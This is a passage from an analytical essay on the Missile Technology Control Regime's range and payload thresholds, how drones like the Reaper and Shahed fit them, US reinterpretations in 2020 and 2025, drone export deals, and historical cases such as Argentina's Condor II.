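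The new Guidelines kept the two thresholds and added a rule about intent. The presumption of denial now also covers any item in the annex, including missiles of any range or payload, if the exporting government judges from "all available, persuasive information" that the buyer means to use it for weapons of mass destruction. Spector notes that the members agreed in 2003 to control unlisted goods on similar grounds.

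This brought back the kind of judgement required by Reagan's 1982 directive. Boucher acknowledged that almost any rocket or unmanned aircraft could carry some weapon of mass destruction, so officials have to look for evidence of the buyer's plans. Van Diepen told a U.S. Senate hearing in June 2002 that the members had agreed to share more intelligence for this purpose. A licensing officer in one country could then learn that a missile customer also had a chemical weapons programme. But the evidence may be weak, and refusing a sale on these grounds accuses the buyer of planning to deliver such weapons, an accusation officials could avoid when they relied on the two numbers.

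The members also added Item 19 to the annex. It covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can fly at least 300 km but cannot carry 500 kg that far. It belongs to Category II, so governments review these exports case by case unless they suspect the buyer's intentions. Ozga records that the item took effect on 1 July 1993. Van Diepen gave the date as 1994, perhaps because he was thinking of American regulations.

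For one group of drones, the current MTCR annex drops the range threshold too. It lists unmanned aircraft that can fly autonomously or beyond the operator's sight and that have a spraying system holding more than 20 litres. Twenty litres of water weigh 20 kg, a twenty-fifth of the Category I payload. The annex includes pesticides among its examples of what such a system might spray, so this entry can cover a crop-dusting drone.

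| What the rule covers | Range | Payload | Default response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category I systems | At least 300 km | At least 500 kg | Strong presumption to deny |
| Other long-range systems (Item 19) | At least 300 km | Any | Case-by-case review |
| Spraying drones (Item 19) | Any | Sprayer of more than 20 litres | Case-by-case review |
| Missiles that a government judges a buyer intends for weapons of mass destruction | Any | Any | Strong presumption to deny |

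### Cheap accuracy

The Pentagon group that proposed the thresholds in 1983 thought a nuclear missile could miss by up to 10 km and still devastate a city. A conventional warhead has to land much closer. The distance at which an explosion does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the weight of explosive, so

explosive needed ∝ (miss distance)³

Cutting the typical miss from 100 metres to 10 metres reduces the explosive needed against a small target by a factor of about 1,000. In the 1980s few countries could aim that well at long range, and a missile that missed by a kilometre had little military use without a nuclear, chemical or biological warhead. Karako writes in the CSIS brief that for many years a ballistic missile programme was the best single sign that a country wanted nuclear weapons.

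Satellite navigation weakened that connection. Gormley explained in 2002 that accurate cruise missiles had previously navigated by comparing the ground below with stored maps. These maps were prohibitively expensive to produce from secret satellite images, and exporters strictly controlled the guidance equipment. An accurate inertial navigation system for an airliner, which works without outside signals, cost about $150,000. A less accurate system cost a third as much, but adding a satellite receiver made it perform far better than the expensive one. Gormley thought this would let a buyer skip about 15 years of guidance development.

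He expected cheap weapons to overwhelm defences. A cruise missile might cost $200,000 and a light aircraft converted to fly without a pilot $50,000, while each Patriot interceptor cost up to $5 million. At $5 million, a defender would pay 25 to 100 times as much per interceptor as the attacker paid per weapon. At the $2 million that the Pentagon hoped to reach, the defender would still pay 10 to 40 times as much.

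Gormley thought large numbers of cheap, slow unmanned aircraft and a modest number of stealthy cruise missiles could appear within five to ten years if the regime's members failed to improve their controls, or if American relations with Russia or China got worse. He also gave reasons for doubt. For example, ballistic missiles carried more prestige, and armies built around tanks and aircraft might struggle to absorb a new weapon.

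Gormley was right about the economics but roughly a decade early. Cheap long-range drones became a weapon of mass bombardment in 2022, when Russia began firing Iranian-designed ones at Ukraine. *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a survey of 2025 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes salvos meant to saturate air defences, much as he had feared. But the largest campaigns have relied more on purpose-built drones than on the converted light aircraft that especially worried him.

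Gormley also misjudged Iran, or at least was too cautious. He told the Senate hearing that Iran was still spending its money on tanks, planes and ships, and questioned how many cruise missiles it could also afford. That limit may have mattered so little because, at the $50,000 each in his own cost figures, a country could buy such weapons without giving up much of its conventional forces.

### Drones that come home

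The annex has put reconnaissance and target drones in the same class as cruise missiles since 1987. Van Diepen told the senators that the regime's term "unmanned air vehicle" covers anything that flies within the atmosphere without a pilot or a rocket motor. Such a vehicle may be armed or unarmed, military or civilian, and as small as a model aeroplane or as large as a jetliner.

The definition was broad for good reason, since an aircraft that can carry a heavy camera to a distant place and back could also carry a bomb there on a one-way flight. But it also covers large surveillance drones, because the features that make them good at surveillance push them over both thresholds. To watch an area for a day, a drone needs a lot of fuel, which gives it a long one-way range under the 2002 definitions. Its cameras, radar and radios add to its payload, because the annex counts removable mission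 equipment.

The American Reaper and Global Hawk are the best-known cases. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* lists both among the drones affected when the United States relaxed its treatment of slower Category I aircraft in 2020.

Ford goes a little too far in arguing that such drones pose no nuclear threat of the kind the founders feared. A Reaper can lift more than the heaviest first bomb in the Livermore estimate. It poses little nuclear threat only because it is slow and easy to shoot down, and because nuclear-armed states have better ways to deliver a bomb. Ford also described slower drones as a low risk for delivering weapons of mass destruction in general, but Van Diepen had told the Senate that unmanned aircraft were "ideally suited" to delivering chemical and biological weapons, which the regime has covered since 1993. The broad definition clearly covers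 too much for the founders' purpose of limiting nuclear delivery, but less clearly for the wider purpose that includes chemical and biological weapons.

The regime's limits caused practical problems well before 2020. The Senate hearing covered a request from the Bush administration for an export version of the Predator, a smaller American drone, that buyers outside NATO could not arm or upgrade beyond those limits. Christopher Bolkcom of the Congressional Research Service thought engineers could make most such aircraft tamper-resistant, but that the result would probably be too limited for customers to want. The regime also affected defensive missiles. Karako writes that a strict American reading of it once blocked foreign sales of Israel's Arrow 3 interceptor, on the theory that a buyer could turn its booster into an offensive missile. Germany is now buying the interceptor.

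### Drones that do not

A one-way attack drone flies to its target and explodes there, like a cruise missile, but is usually smaller, slower and much cheaper. The table compares the Reaper with the Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia has used against Ukraine. The figures are commonly published ones, but those for the Shahed are estimates and vary between versions.

| | Reaper | Shahed-136 |
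|---|---|---|
| Normal use | Surveillance and strikes, then returns | Destroys itself on the target |
| Range | About 1,850 km | 1,000 to 2,500 km |
| Payload | About 1,700 kg | About 50 kg |
| Cruising speed | About 370 km/h | About 185 km/h |
| Category under the annex | Category I | Category II (Item 19) |

The Shahed flies at least three times the threshold range with about a tenth of the threshold payload. Trading range for payload cannot bring it into Category I, because the whole drone weighs about 200 kg and could not lift 500 kg. An exporter that followed the MTCR would therefore review a Shahed sale case by case, while a Reaper sale would face the presumption of denial.

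The annex also applies its thresholds to each vehicle separately. Ten Shaheds can deliver as much explosive as one missile at the Category I threshold, and a buyer could order thousands without any of them crossing it. Assessing each vehicle separately made sense for nuclear weapons, since one vehicle has to carry the whole bomb, but it makes much less sense for conventional attacks, where the damage depends on the size of the salvo.

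SIPRI reports that in 2025 states used missiles and armed drones for precision strikes on infrastructure and strategic targets deep inside enemy territory. Better guidance, propulsion and payloads are making one-way drones more like short-range missiles, and the MTCR covers only some of these weapons. The regime's strictest category would leave out many of the weapons it should cover if its purpose were to prevent such attacks. But if its purpose is still to stop the delivery of nuclear weapons, the annex classifies the Shahed correctly, because the drone cannot carry even the lightest warhead in the Livermore estimate.

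CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies* accuses Russia of circumventing the MTCR Guidelines to receive Shaheds from Iran. Russia undermined the regime's aims, but it is hard to identify a guideline that it evaded. The Guidelines restrict exports, and Russia was the importer. Iran, the exporter, has never been a member, so a lower payload threshold would not have bound it either.

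### New weapons and new fears

In some of these cases, technology changed what a weapon of a given size could do, or what kind of machine met the definition. In others, governments began to fear something the regime's founders had known about and left out.

The 1993 reform belongs mostly to the second kind. Armies had used chemical weapons since the First World War, and the founders already knew that a chemical warhead could be light. The Gulf War made the members care enough about such warheads to control the missiles that could carry them.

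Surveillance drones are a case of physical drift. The danger from nuclear missiles stayed the same, but engineers built a growing number of useful aircraft that exceeded both thresholds and had little to do with that danger. One-way attack drones involve both changes. Cheap accuracy is new and has greatly increased what 50 kg of explosive can achieve. But Germany fired an inaccurate one-way drone, the V-1, at London in 1944, and the regime's founders still chose not to restrict most conventional weapons. Governments now worry more about conventional attacks on their cities and power stations, partly because the weapons have improved and partly because they have seen such attacks on Ukraine.

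None of these developments made a country's first nuclear warhead lighter. The 500 kg threshold is therefore still a fair proxy for the danger it was originally meant to address, but a poor one for several others that people have since applied it to.

If the definition catches a new kind of machine that members never meant to restrict, they can redraw it and keep their purpose, but if they fear a different weapon, they must first agree to restrict trade in it. A payload threshold of 50 kg would put the Shahed in Category I, but also BrahMos, Storm Shadow and many other weapons that members sell. In a survey of just under 700 types of drone that Gormley described to the Senate, nearly 80 per cent, or roughly 550 types, could fly beyond 300 km with a small payload, and about 20 per cent could reach 1,000 km. Members would find it very hard to maintain a presumption of denial for so many products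 that governments and companies want to buy.

### What governments could measure instead

In the CSIS brief, Karako makes the most developed of the recent proposals. His "less technical, and recipient-centric approach" would stop relying on a measurement of the weapon and set a strong presumption of approval for close allies. He would keep the annex as a guide to what hostile countries should not receive, and the rule that members do not undercut each other's refusals. A bill in Congress would similarly remove the presumption of denial for NATO members, other designated allies and the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries.

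Karako's own examples show how hard it is to judge the recipient. He describes Taiwan's 1978 test of the Ching Feng missile, which allegedly drew on American Lance technology and on designs that Israel had passed to Taiwan. Both countries were friends of the United States, and the technology apparently spread anyway. He also observes, about another agreement, that even NATO allies could not agree on which groups are terrorists. The MTCR's 35 members, including Russia, would find it at least as hard to agree on which governments deserve long-range missiles. Judging the recipient could work as American policy, but it would not give the members a common threshold.

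In CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), a recorded discussion, Heather Williams raises the objection that the United States would be walking away from yet another arms control arrangement. Karako accepts the description but adds that it has not happened yet. He had argued earlier that, even without the MTCR, exports would still face restrictions like those on fighter aircraft, covering end use, technology security and human rights. He is right that exports would not be unrestricted. But each government sets most of those rules for itself, whereas the thresholds gave members a common standard they could hold one another to.

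Older proposals would measure a different property of the weapon. Gormley wanted a presumption of denial for stealthy cruise missiles with a range above 300 km, regardless of payload. He argued that stealth gave them the properties that had made ballistic missiles alarming: they were hard to stop, arrived with little warning and had a similar shock effect. The members had already struggled to agree on how strictly to control such missiles. A stealth threshold would also be hard to check, because an aircraft's radar signature changes with the angle and the type of radar, and governments keep the figures secret. It would probably miss the Shahed, which is dangerous mainly because it is cheap and numerous.

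Accuracy would be hard to use as a threshold. The Pentagon group included it in 1983, but the 10 km figure would now cover almost every guided weapon, and even a threshold of 10 metres would cover a great many ordinary ones. Accuracy also depends on navigation equipment that a buyer can replace more easily than an engine or an airframe, so it may change after the sale.

In 2020, Ford pointed to a more radical alternative. He warned that time can damage "even the wisest set of standards" if they depend on fixed technical parameters, and noted that American diplomats were trying to define irresponsible conduct in cyberspace by its effects, whatever tools the attacker used. Judging by effects works for an attack that has already happened, but a licensing officer has to decide before the buyer has done anything, and so needs either a prediction about the buyer or a measurable feature of the product.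 For large drones, the United States chose a measurable feature, maximum speed.

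## The reclassification of large drones

The United States first tried to add a speed limit to the MTCR's annex, which would have changed the rule for all 35 members. Amendments need every member's consent, and some members would not agree, so the United States left the text alone and changed how it applied the rule to its own exports. A government can reinterpret the rule by itself, but the other 34 may keep interpreting the text as before.

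### How members amend the annex

A member that wants to change the annex usually starts with the Technical Experts Meeting, where specialists from the member governments work through definitions and measurements. All the members then decide by consensus at the yearly plenary, so a single objection can stop a change. The procedure is slow, but it produced the controls on missiles with light payloads and, in 2002, the definitions of range and payload.

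Agreement became harder as the regime grew. The seven founders were allies who had negotiated the rules among themselves. By 2017 there were 35 members, each with a veto. Russia had joined in 1995, when its relations with Washington were fairly good, but by 2017 it was under American sanctions for seizing Crimea. But the current annex dates from 2024, which suggests that members could still agree on less contentious revisions after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

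### The speed proposal

At the 2017 plenary the United States circulated a paper on drone exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). In March 2018 it formally proposed to the technical experts that members treat a drone that crossed both Category I thresholds as Category II if its maximum speed was below 800 km/h. The proposal defined cruise missiles because the relaxation was not meant to cover them. It did not change the controls on complete production facilities or on technology for building whole aircraft.

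A Reaper cruises at less than half the proposed limit of 800 km/h. Ford writes that this limit was also below the speed of known cruise missiles and of most unmanned combat aircraft. But a speed limit alone could not cover every weapon, because a large one-way drone might fly as slowly as a Shahed and still carry 500 kg. Only the definition of a cruise missile could have kept such a drone under the presumption of denial.

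The Black Shaheen dispute had shown that a threshold needs an agreed method of measurement. Under the American proposal, officials would have used the never-exceed speed or maximum operating speed from an aircraft's airworthiness standards, assuming still air and a standard atmosphere. A licensing officer could often have looked this figure up. But manufacturers partly choose these speeds. A company whose drone could reach 820 km/h might certify it for 790, much as missile makers advertise a range of 280 km. The proposed definition of speed thus relied on the kind of operating restriction that the 2002 definition of range disregards.

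American diplomats pressed the idea for more than two years, at five meetings of the technical experts, two meetings of the Reinforced Points of Contact forum, and two plenaries. They offered to lower the limit to 700 km/h, which would have left a wider gap below the speed of cruise missiles, and to exclude drones specially designed for stealth. Many members supported the proposal, but it never won consensus. Ford complains that a single country, "such as, for instance, a bellicose geopolitical revisionist", can hold up a reform indefinitely. He probably meant Russia, but he names nobody and elsewhere blames foot-dragging "by some", so there may have been more than one holdout.

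### The policy of July 2020

On 24 July 2020, the State Department announced that the United States would use its "national discretion" to treat selected Category I drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II (Ortagus, 2020, *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Export Policy*).

The national policy dropped the 700 km/h compromise. Ford says it did not need the wider gap because it did not apply to cruise missiles, but the proposal to the other members had excluded cruise missiles too. It is more likely that Washington had offered the lower figure to win votes and no longer needed them. Ford's description of the national policy also omits the exclusion for stealthy designs, though he says that advanced combat drones would still face the presumption of denial.

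On paper the legal effect was narrow. The annex did not change, and the drones remained in Category I. BIS's *UAV Policy Update*, a set of answers from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gives the details for drones with both civilian and military uses. An exporter still needs a licence for every destination except Canada, and the drone keeps its classification number. But officials used to start from a strong presumption of denial, and since a rule of January 2021 they have reviewed each application on its merits. They ask whether the export would support weapons of mass destruction or military activities contrary to American security, and whether someone might divert it to such uses. The same review applies to controlled parts that a buyer needs to develop or make these drones, although Ford said the United States would still refuse to export production facilities and the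 technology for whole aircraft.

The State Department reviews sales of military drones such as the Reaper under the Conventional Arms Transfer Policy, the general American policy on arms sales. The United States also promised to keep notifying other members before Category I transfers. A buyer still had to ask permission before putting weapons on an unarmed drone.

Ford argues that all this was consistent with the Guidelines because a presumption, unlike a prohibition, can be overcome. He compares it to the presumption of innocence. This comparison is weak because a court weighs the evidence about one defendant, while the 2020 policy declared the presumption overcome in advance for a whole class of aircraft. The Guidelines also allow Category I transfers only on rare occasions, which is hard to reconcile with a policy meant partly to win back a market. Ford is more convincing when he says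 that the United States had at least stated publicly when it would overcome the presumption.

### The decision of September 2025

The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy, and in January 2025 it added flexibility for exporting all kinds of Category I systems to trusted partners. The second Trump administration then went further on drones. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the State Department told congressional committees on 3 September 2025, and announced publicly on 15 September, that it would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for manned fighter aircraft.

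| Step | Drones covered | Effect | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal, March 2018 | Under 800 km/h, not cruise missiles | Treat as Category II | All members, if they had agreed |
| Revised proposal | Under 700 km/h, not cruise missiles or specially designed stealthy drones | Treat as Category II | All members, if they had agreed |
| Policy, July 2020 | Selected drones under 800 km/h | Case-by-case review | United States |
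| Decision, September 2025 | Drones, apparently at any speed | Review like fighter aircraft | United States |

Stone (2025), in *Trump to reinterpret 1987 missile treaty to sell heavy attack drones abroad*, had first reported the change for Reuters ten days earlier. Because the MTCR is not a treaty, Washington could change its practice without withdrawing from anything. The department did not amend the annex, and it still called the regime "an important component" of American security policy. Ordinary arms-export law continues to apply.

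Karako, in the CSIS brief, takes the decision to mean that Washington will no longer consider drone sales under the MTCR at all. The State Department describes a milder change, with sales reviewed case by case under the arms transfer policy, "which accounts for nonproliferation factors". On either reading, drone sales no longer face a presumption of denial.

The Saudi request suggests that the presumption of denial had not been the only obstacle. Stone reported that the change would unlock the sale of more than 100 drones of the MQ-9 Reaper family, which Saudi Arabia had requested that spring. But the MQ-9 was slow enough to have qualified for case-by-case review since 2020. President Biden had taken a harder line on arms for Saudi Arabia in 2021 because of how the kingdom used American equipment in Yemen. Karako also blames the State Department's non-proliferation offices, which wrote the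 guidance for the 2020 policy and, in his view, added delays and conditions. For the MQ-9, the 2025 decision probably mattered most as a signal to officials that the administration wanted these sales. Its larger formal effect was on faster drones, which the 2020 policy had left under the presumption of denial.

### What has been sold

| Buyer | Aircraft | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 8 MQ-9Bs | Approved March 2025, signed May 2025 |
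| Saudi Arabia | Up to 130 MQ-9Bs and 200 jet drones | In negotiation, November 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates | MQ-9Bs for maritime use | Offer open, November 2025 |
| Italy | 2 MQ-9As | Ordered by September 2026, delivery due at the end of 2027 |

Qatar's purchase came before the September 2025 decision. Qatari officials first asked for armed drones in 2020 and grew frustrated with the Biden administration's slow handling of the request (Breaking Defense, 2025). Washington approved the sale in March 2025, and the two governments signed the deal in May, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf (Breaking Defense, 2025).

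The Saudi deal is much bigger. In November 2025 David Alexander, who runs the aircraft business of the Reaper's maker, General Atomics, told Breaking Defense that the deal was "still in the works" and might include up to 200 Gambits, jet drones designed to fly alongside piloted fighters (*Saudis could buy up to 200 CCA drones, in addition to MQ-9s*). He also said that the Emirati offer was moving again after some conditions were removed a few weeks earlier. Even if Saudi Arabia has signed since then, large deliveries by late 2026 are unlikely. General Atomics' *Italy Orders Two More MQ-9A Block 5 Reapers* (2026) suggests that Italy, which has flown the Reaper for years, must wait more than a year for two more. Italy's order also owes little to the new policy, since the United States was already selling Category I drones to Italy, France, Germany and Britain.

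Treating drones like fighters does not guarantee an easy sale. The Emirati drones were held up because they were once part of a package with the F-35, the most advanced fighter that the United States exports. But reviewing drones as fighters can also make approval easier. In September 2026 the State Department cleared a possible sale of F-35s to Saudi Arabia (Reuters, *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia*, 2026). Selling the kingdom a stealth fighter would be inconsistent with refusing it a slow propeller drone as too dangerous.

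### Further easing in 2026

Without the presumption of denial, a drone sale depends on general American policy on arms exports, which has become more commercial. In February 2026 the administration issued a new strategy, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026) presents partly as a way to speed up sales of American equipment. The law firm Miller & Chevalier says the strategy arguably ranks the strength of the American arms industry above some older concerns, including regional stability.

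The Commerce Department eased its own drone rules in August. It raised the flight time that triggers one national-security control from 30 minutes to three hours and dropped a test of how well the drone copes with gusts, according to CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026). These limits apply to smaller drones with civilian uses, far below Category I. The department tightened controls for some destinations at the same time.

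A White House defence-industrial strategy published that month could matter more. *США намерены упростить экспортный контроль за вооружениями* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, says that the strategy leaves open a further loosening of American limits on missile technology for close allies. That loosening has not yet happened.

### Whether large drones are a nuclear threat

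Supporters of the change first argue that these aircraft are not practical vehicles for nuclear weapons. R. Clarke Cooper, then an assistant secretary of state, said in 2020 that the drones covered by the policy posed no risk of delivering weapons of mass destruction, as quoted in Airforce Technology. The Congressional Research Service also points to 2014 and 2018 reports in which RAND, a research institute, played down the danger of someone turning drones into cruise missiles.

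This is mostly right for nuclear weapons and slow drones, but "no risk" is too strong for chemical and biological weapons, which a slow aircraft can spray. The research service considers it unclear how the speed criterion affects the spread of such weapons.

The claim also supports the 2020 policy much better than the 2025 one. When Ford defended the speed limit, he assured readers that advanced combat drones would still face a presumption of denial because they posed a higher risk. Five years later, Washington seems to have dropped that safeguard. Stone reports that officials timed the change to benefit makers of large jet-powered drones. A drone that can keep up with a fighter is harder to shoot down than a Reaper, so defending its export requires a different argument.

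### Competition from other sellers

That other argument is usually that China, Turkey and Israel sell drones anyway, so American restraint loses sales without keeping the aircraft from anyone. *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* (Dent and Rumley, 2025) notes that five American partners have bought Chinese drones: Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Iraq. Chinese and Saudi firms have also set up a joint venture to make drones. *Trump plans to bypass restrictions on drone sales to foreign countries* (Ynet News) reports that Israel has become a leading exporter of heavy drones in the Middle East while restrictions held back its American rivals.

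Of the three competitors, only Turkey belongs to the MTCR, which it joined in 1997. China and Israel are outside it, although both have promised Washington to follow its rules. Turkey's best-known drone export, the Bayraktar TB2, is lighter and shorter-ranged than a Reaper and falls outside Category I. Turkey therefore did well by making a smaller aircraft, under the same rule that American companies complained about.

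This fits an objection that Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, raised in 2020, as quoted by the Arms Control Association. She said that the market was moving towards smaller drones, to which the Category I restraints do not apply, and that the new policy would not win the United States customers in markets that China and Israel already dominated. There is also less evidence of heavy drone exports from outside the regime than the rhetoric suggests. According to the research service, press and expert reports name only China and the United Arab Emirates as exporters of Category I drones from outside the regime, and an Emirati official denied in 2018 that the country made or exported any.

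Karako gives the example of Ukraine, which was flying Turkish Bayraktar TB2s instead of American drones when Russia invaded in February 2022, and he blames the MTCR. But Stone writes that the United States has withheld large drones from Ukraine for fear that their technology would fall into enemy hands. That fear would have applied under any export rule, and the MTCR's presumption of denial would not have stopped an American company from selling Kyiv a drone the size of a TB2.

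The competition argument also applies to much more than drones. North Korea sells ballistic missiles to almost anyone who will pay, but few people conclude that the MTCR's members should do the same. Ford accepts that any restraint leaves some of the market to outsiders, and argues that this loss is worth bearing for dangerous systems but pointless for harmless ones. The competition argument therefore depends on the earlier argument about danger, and can't replace it where the case for danger is weak.

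### Influence and oversight

Supporters also argue that when Washington refuses a sale, it loses influence over how the buyer uses its drones. Buyers of American drones need consent to transfer them, American officials may check how they are used, and buyers of Category I drones must consult regularly with Washington about their use. Karako says that Chinese sellers do not attach the same restrictions. Dent and Rumley add that partners with American drones can operate more easily alongside American forces.

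Critics doubt that the conditions do enough. Senator Bob Menendez called the 2020 policy reckless and said that it would put deadly weapons in the hands of human rights abusers. Saudi Arabia is evidence against the supporters' view, because it already had American weapons on American terms when its air campaign in Yemen killed large numbers of civilians. Washington could still withhold weapons afterwards, as Biden did in 2021, and it would not have this leverage over a buyer of Chinese drones. The leverage is a real benefit, but it depends on a president who is willing to offend a large customer.

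The oversight argument is even weaker if the buyer learns to make the aircraft. Alexander said that a Saudi purchase of Gambits would include some production in the kingdom. If the version on offer falls in Category I, the ban on exporting production facilities would apply. The ban might not cover local work on minor parts, however, and Alexander spoke only of "indigenous content".

Dent and Rumley welcome the 2025 decision but want strict non-proliferation terms and strong oversight, partly to protect American technology. They wrote the day after the announcement, when it was not clear which drones Washington would sell or to whom.

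### Calls to end the presumption

Karako called the 2025 decision "welcome, overdue, and wholly insufficient". The State Department justified it by saying that controls on missile technology must keep up with the times, but changed only the treatment of drones. Karako wants a presumption of approval for close allies. He also wants the United States to help them build missile factories, for example in Japan and Australia for Tomahawks or hypersonic weapons. The ban on production facilities now rules this out. If the MTCR cannot accommodate such help, he wants the United States to leave it.

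His colleague Kari Bingen argues in the CSIS discussion that foreign sales would give new weapons companies other buyers. American officials tell her that they do not want to be these companies' only customer. In July 2026, the Heritage Foundation asked Congress to have the executive branch update old export controls on a regular schedule.

Karako argues that allies without strong conventional missiles will be tempted to seek a nuclear deterrent, so arming them serves the regime's original purpose. He mentions Japanese leaders who have raised the idea of sharing American nuclear weapons, and polls in South Korea. But South Korea has been free of American limits on its missiles since 2021 and has a large arsenal of them, and by his own account public support for nuclear weapons remains. Long-range missiles may reduce the temptation, but they have not removed it in the one country that has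 tested the idea.

### Whether other states followed

Before any of these policies took effect, Van Diepen warned in a February 2018 speech that relaxing the controls on drones could set a precedent. Members might later argue that ballistic and cruise missiles, too, now have mainly conventional uses, and relax the controls on them as well. So far the United States has gone furthest in that direction, with its January 2025 guidance on missiles and the further easing it was considering by August 2026.

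There is little evidence on whether other members followed the United States, because licensing decisions are mostly secret and a government could follow without announcing it. South Korea's reported decision in 2024 to allow exports of 500 km missiles may reflect a looser reading of the rules, but it seems to have been a response to Gulf customers rather than to the US example. If Wilson and Swope are right that no other member read its commitments as strictly as the United States did, some had little need to reinterpret them.

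China revised its own drone export controls in October 2026, effective 18 November. It requires licences for certain drones, autopilots and engines, and gives non-proliferation as one reason, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, reports that Beijing tightened the rules for some riskier items and eased them for products now in wide civilian use. The three-hour endurance figure is the one Washington had adopted two months earlier, though neither report says China copied it. The Chinese controls also cover drones with large spraying systems, as the MTCR's annex does, so on that point at least China was still keeping close to the regime's list, although it is not a member.

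## How far the thresholds restrained the spread of missiles

In 2018 Spector argued that the thresholds had restrained proliferation, and that the spread of missiles able to deliver weapons of mass destruction had been suppressed "to a remarkable degree". He counted ten states with both powerful missiles and such weapons: the nine nuclear powers, and Syria with its chemical weapons. Iran, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Taiwan, Yemen, possibly Ukraine and a few states with ageing Scuds had such missiles but not the weapons, and most countries had neither.

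Most countries have never tried to acquire a missile of this size, so the small number that have one does not show that the MTCR limited their spread. Crediting the regime requires evidence that export refusals made missiles more expensive and slower to build, that the common threshold gave diplomats a specific demand to make, and that some governments gave up programmes as a result.

### Cost and delay

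Bowen found signs of delay in Brazil and India. The members' embargo nearly halted work on Brazil's satellite launcher, the VLS, although Brazil had reportedly obtained guidance technology on the black market. India kept building missiles, but Bowen judged in 1997 that it would have got much further without the embargo.

He also cites Aaron Karp, a scholar of missile proliferation, who noticed that most developing countries were still working with variants of the Scud or of the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, and that only Brazil, Israel and India had got beyond that technology. All three had started early enough to receive Western help before suppliers cut it off. This fits the idea that denial worked, though the early starters may also have had better engineers and more money.

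Most of this restraint came from the controls on components. A country that cannot buy gyroscopes or motor casings loses time wherever the range threshold for complete missiles is set. The range and payload thresholds mattered indirectly, because they determine which stages and engines count as Category I. Enforcement was patchy. The Arms Control Association cites a 2002 finding by Congress's audit office that 65 per cent of members were not reporting their export refusals on time.

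Sales of complete missiles are a better test of the numbers. Pollack, in *Ballistic Trajectory*, reconstructed deliveries of ballistic missiles to developing countries from American government data. He found about 1,200 between 1987 and 2009, nearly 90 per cent of them by 1993. North Korea supplied more than 40 per cent of the total, and Russia (earlier the Soviet Union) and China supplied the rest. His proportions imply roughly these figures:

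| Supplier | 1987–1993 | 1994–2009 | Fall in yearly deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 400 | 80 | About 90% |
| Soviet Union/Russia and China | 680 | 40 | About 97% |

The trade was therefore heaviest in the regime's first years, when none of the main sellers belonged to it. North Korea never accepted the rules, yet its sales fell almost as steeply as those of Russia and China, which had promised to follow them. Restraint by sellers cannot explain the fall in North Korea's sales. Russian and Chinese sales fell slightly further, as one would expect if the promises had some effect, but the data are too rough to conclude much from the difference.

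Pollack attributes the decline mainly to falling demand. Iran and Pakistan had learned to make their own missiles. Gulf monarchies already had as many as they wanted, and after the 1991 Gulf War they preferred Western aircraft, cruise missiles and missile defences. The United States also pressed some buyers to stop buying. Yemen promised to buy no more Scuds after the Spanish navy briefly detained a ship carrying 15 of them in December 2002.

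North Korea gained a larger share of the market for complete missiles, but that market had shrunk to a fraction of its former size. These figures also count against the argument in the Heritage Foundation's *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense* that better enforcement among members would mainly raise the profits of sellers outside the regime. The argument may hold better for components, since seizures of North Korean missile parts and materials peaked between 1996 and 2000.

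### Condor II

Argentina began the Condor II after losing the Falklands War in 1982, because its air force wanted a missile that could reach the islands from the mainland. According to NTI, the design was meant to carry 500 kg over 1,000 km. Iraq agreed to pay about three-quarters of the cost, more than $3 billion. Egypt acted as a go-between, and Argentina hosted the work. A Swiss-based group, Consen, managed the technical side, drawing on some 20 firms and more than 150 West European engineers. Bowen writes that Iraq and Egypt were to receive 200 missiles each.

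The founding of the MTCR did not immediately cut off these suppliers. In the winter of 1987–88 it emerged that firms in several member states were still helping the project. Sweden and Switzerland had not yet joined the regime. The members discussed the project at their first policy meeting, in September 1988, and the United States pressured the European governments and Argentina.

In 1988 American prosecutors charged Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born scientist, over the smuggling. He later pleaded guilty to illegally exporting 436 pounds of a carbon material for rocket nozzles. Egypt's president dismissed his defence minister over the affair, and Egypt left the project in 1989. Iraq withdrew its money the same year, after its war with Iran ended and oil prices dipped.

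Argentina could hardly continue alone. Inflation had reached 40 per cent a month, the country was behind on its foreign debt, and by one estimate finishing the missile would cost $6.6 billion or more. The guidance system still had serious faults. In September 1989 the US government told President Carlos Menem that Argentina would risk losing American credits and funding if it continued the project. Menem overruled the air force and shut it down.

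Dismantling the Condor II, which had never flown, took until 1993. That February the United States agreed to sell Argentina advanced computers, nuclear technology and aeronautical guidance systems. In September the Los Angeles Times' *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq* (1993) reported that Argentina had handed over the last "missing" parts under American pressure and wanted access to more technology in return.

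Bowen thinks the project ended largely because of the members' embargo and American diplomacy. Both mattered, but the loss of Iraq's money during a debt crisis might have been enough to end it. The exact thresholds mattered very little, since a missile meant to fly 1,000 km would also have exceeded a limit of 500 or 700 km. The regime helped more by giving the United States a commitment it could cite to the West German, French and Italian governments when their companies kept selling.

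### South Africa

South Africa developed a long-range missile with Israeli help as a possible carrier for its nuclear warheads, and tested a large rocket in July 1989, according to NTI's *South Africa Missile Overview*. The rocket soon lost its military purpose. The Wisconsin Project's *South Africa Missile and Nuclear Milestones* records that President F.W. de Klerk ordered an end to the nuclear weapons programme that year, and that South Africa joined the NPT in 1991. When the United States imposed sanctions over the Israeli technology in September 1991, South Africa said the rocket was a peaceful satellite launcher.

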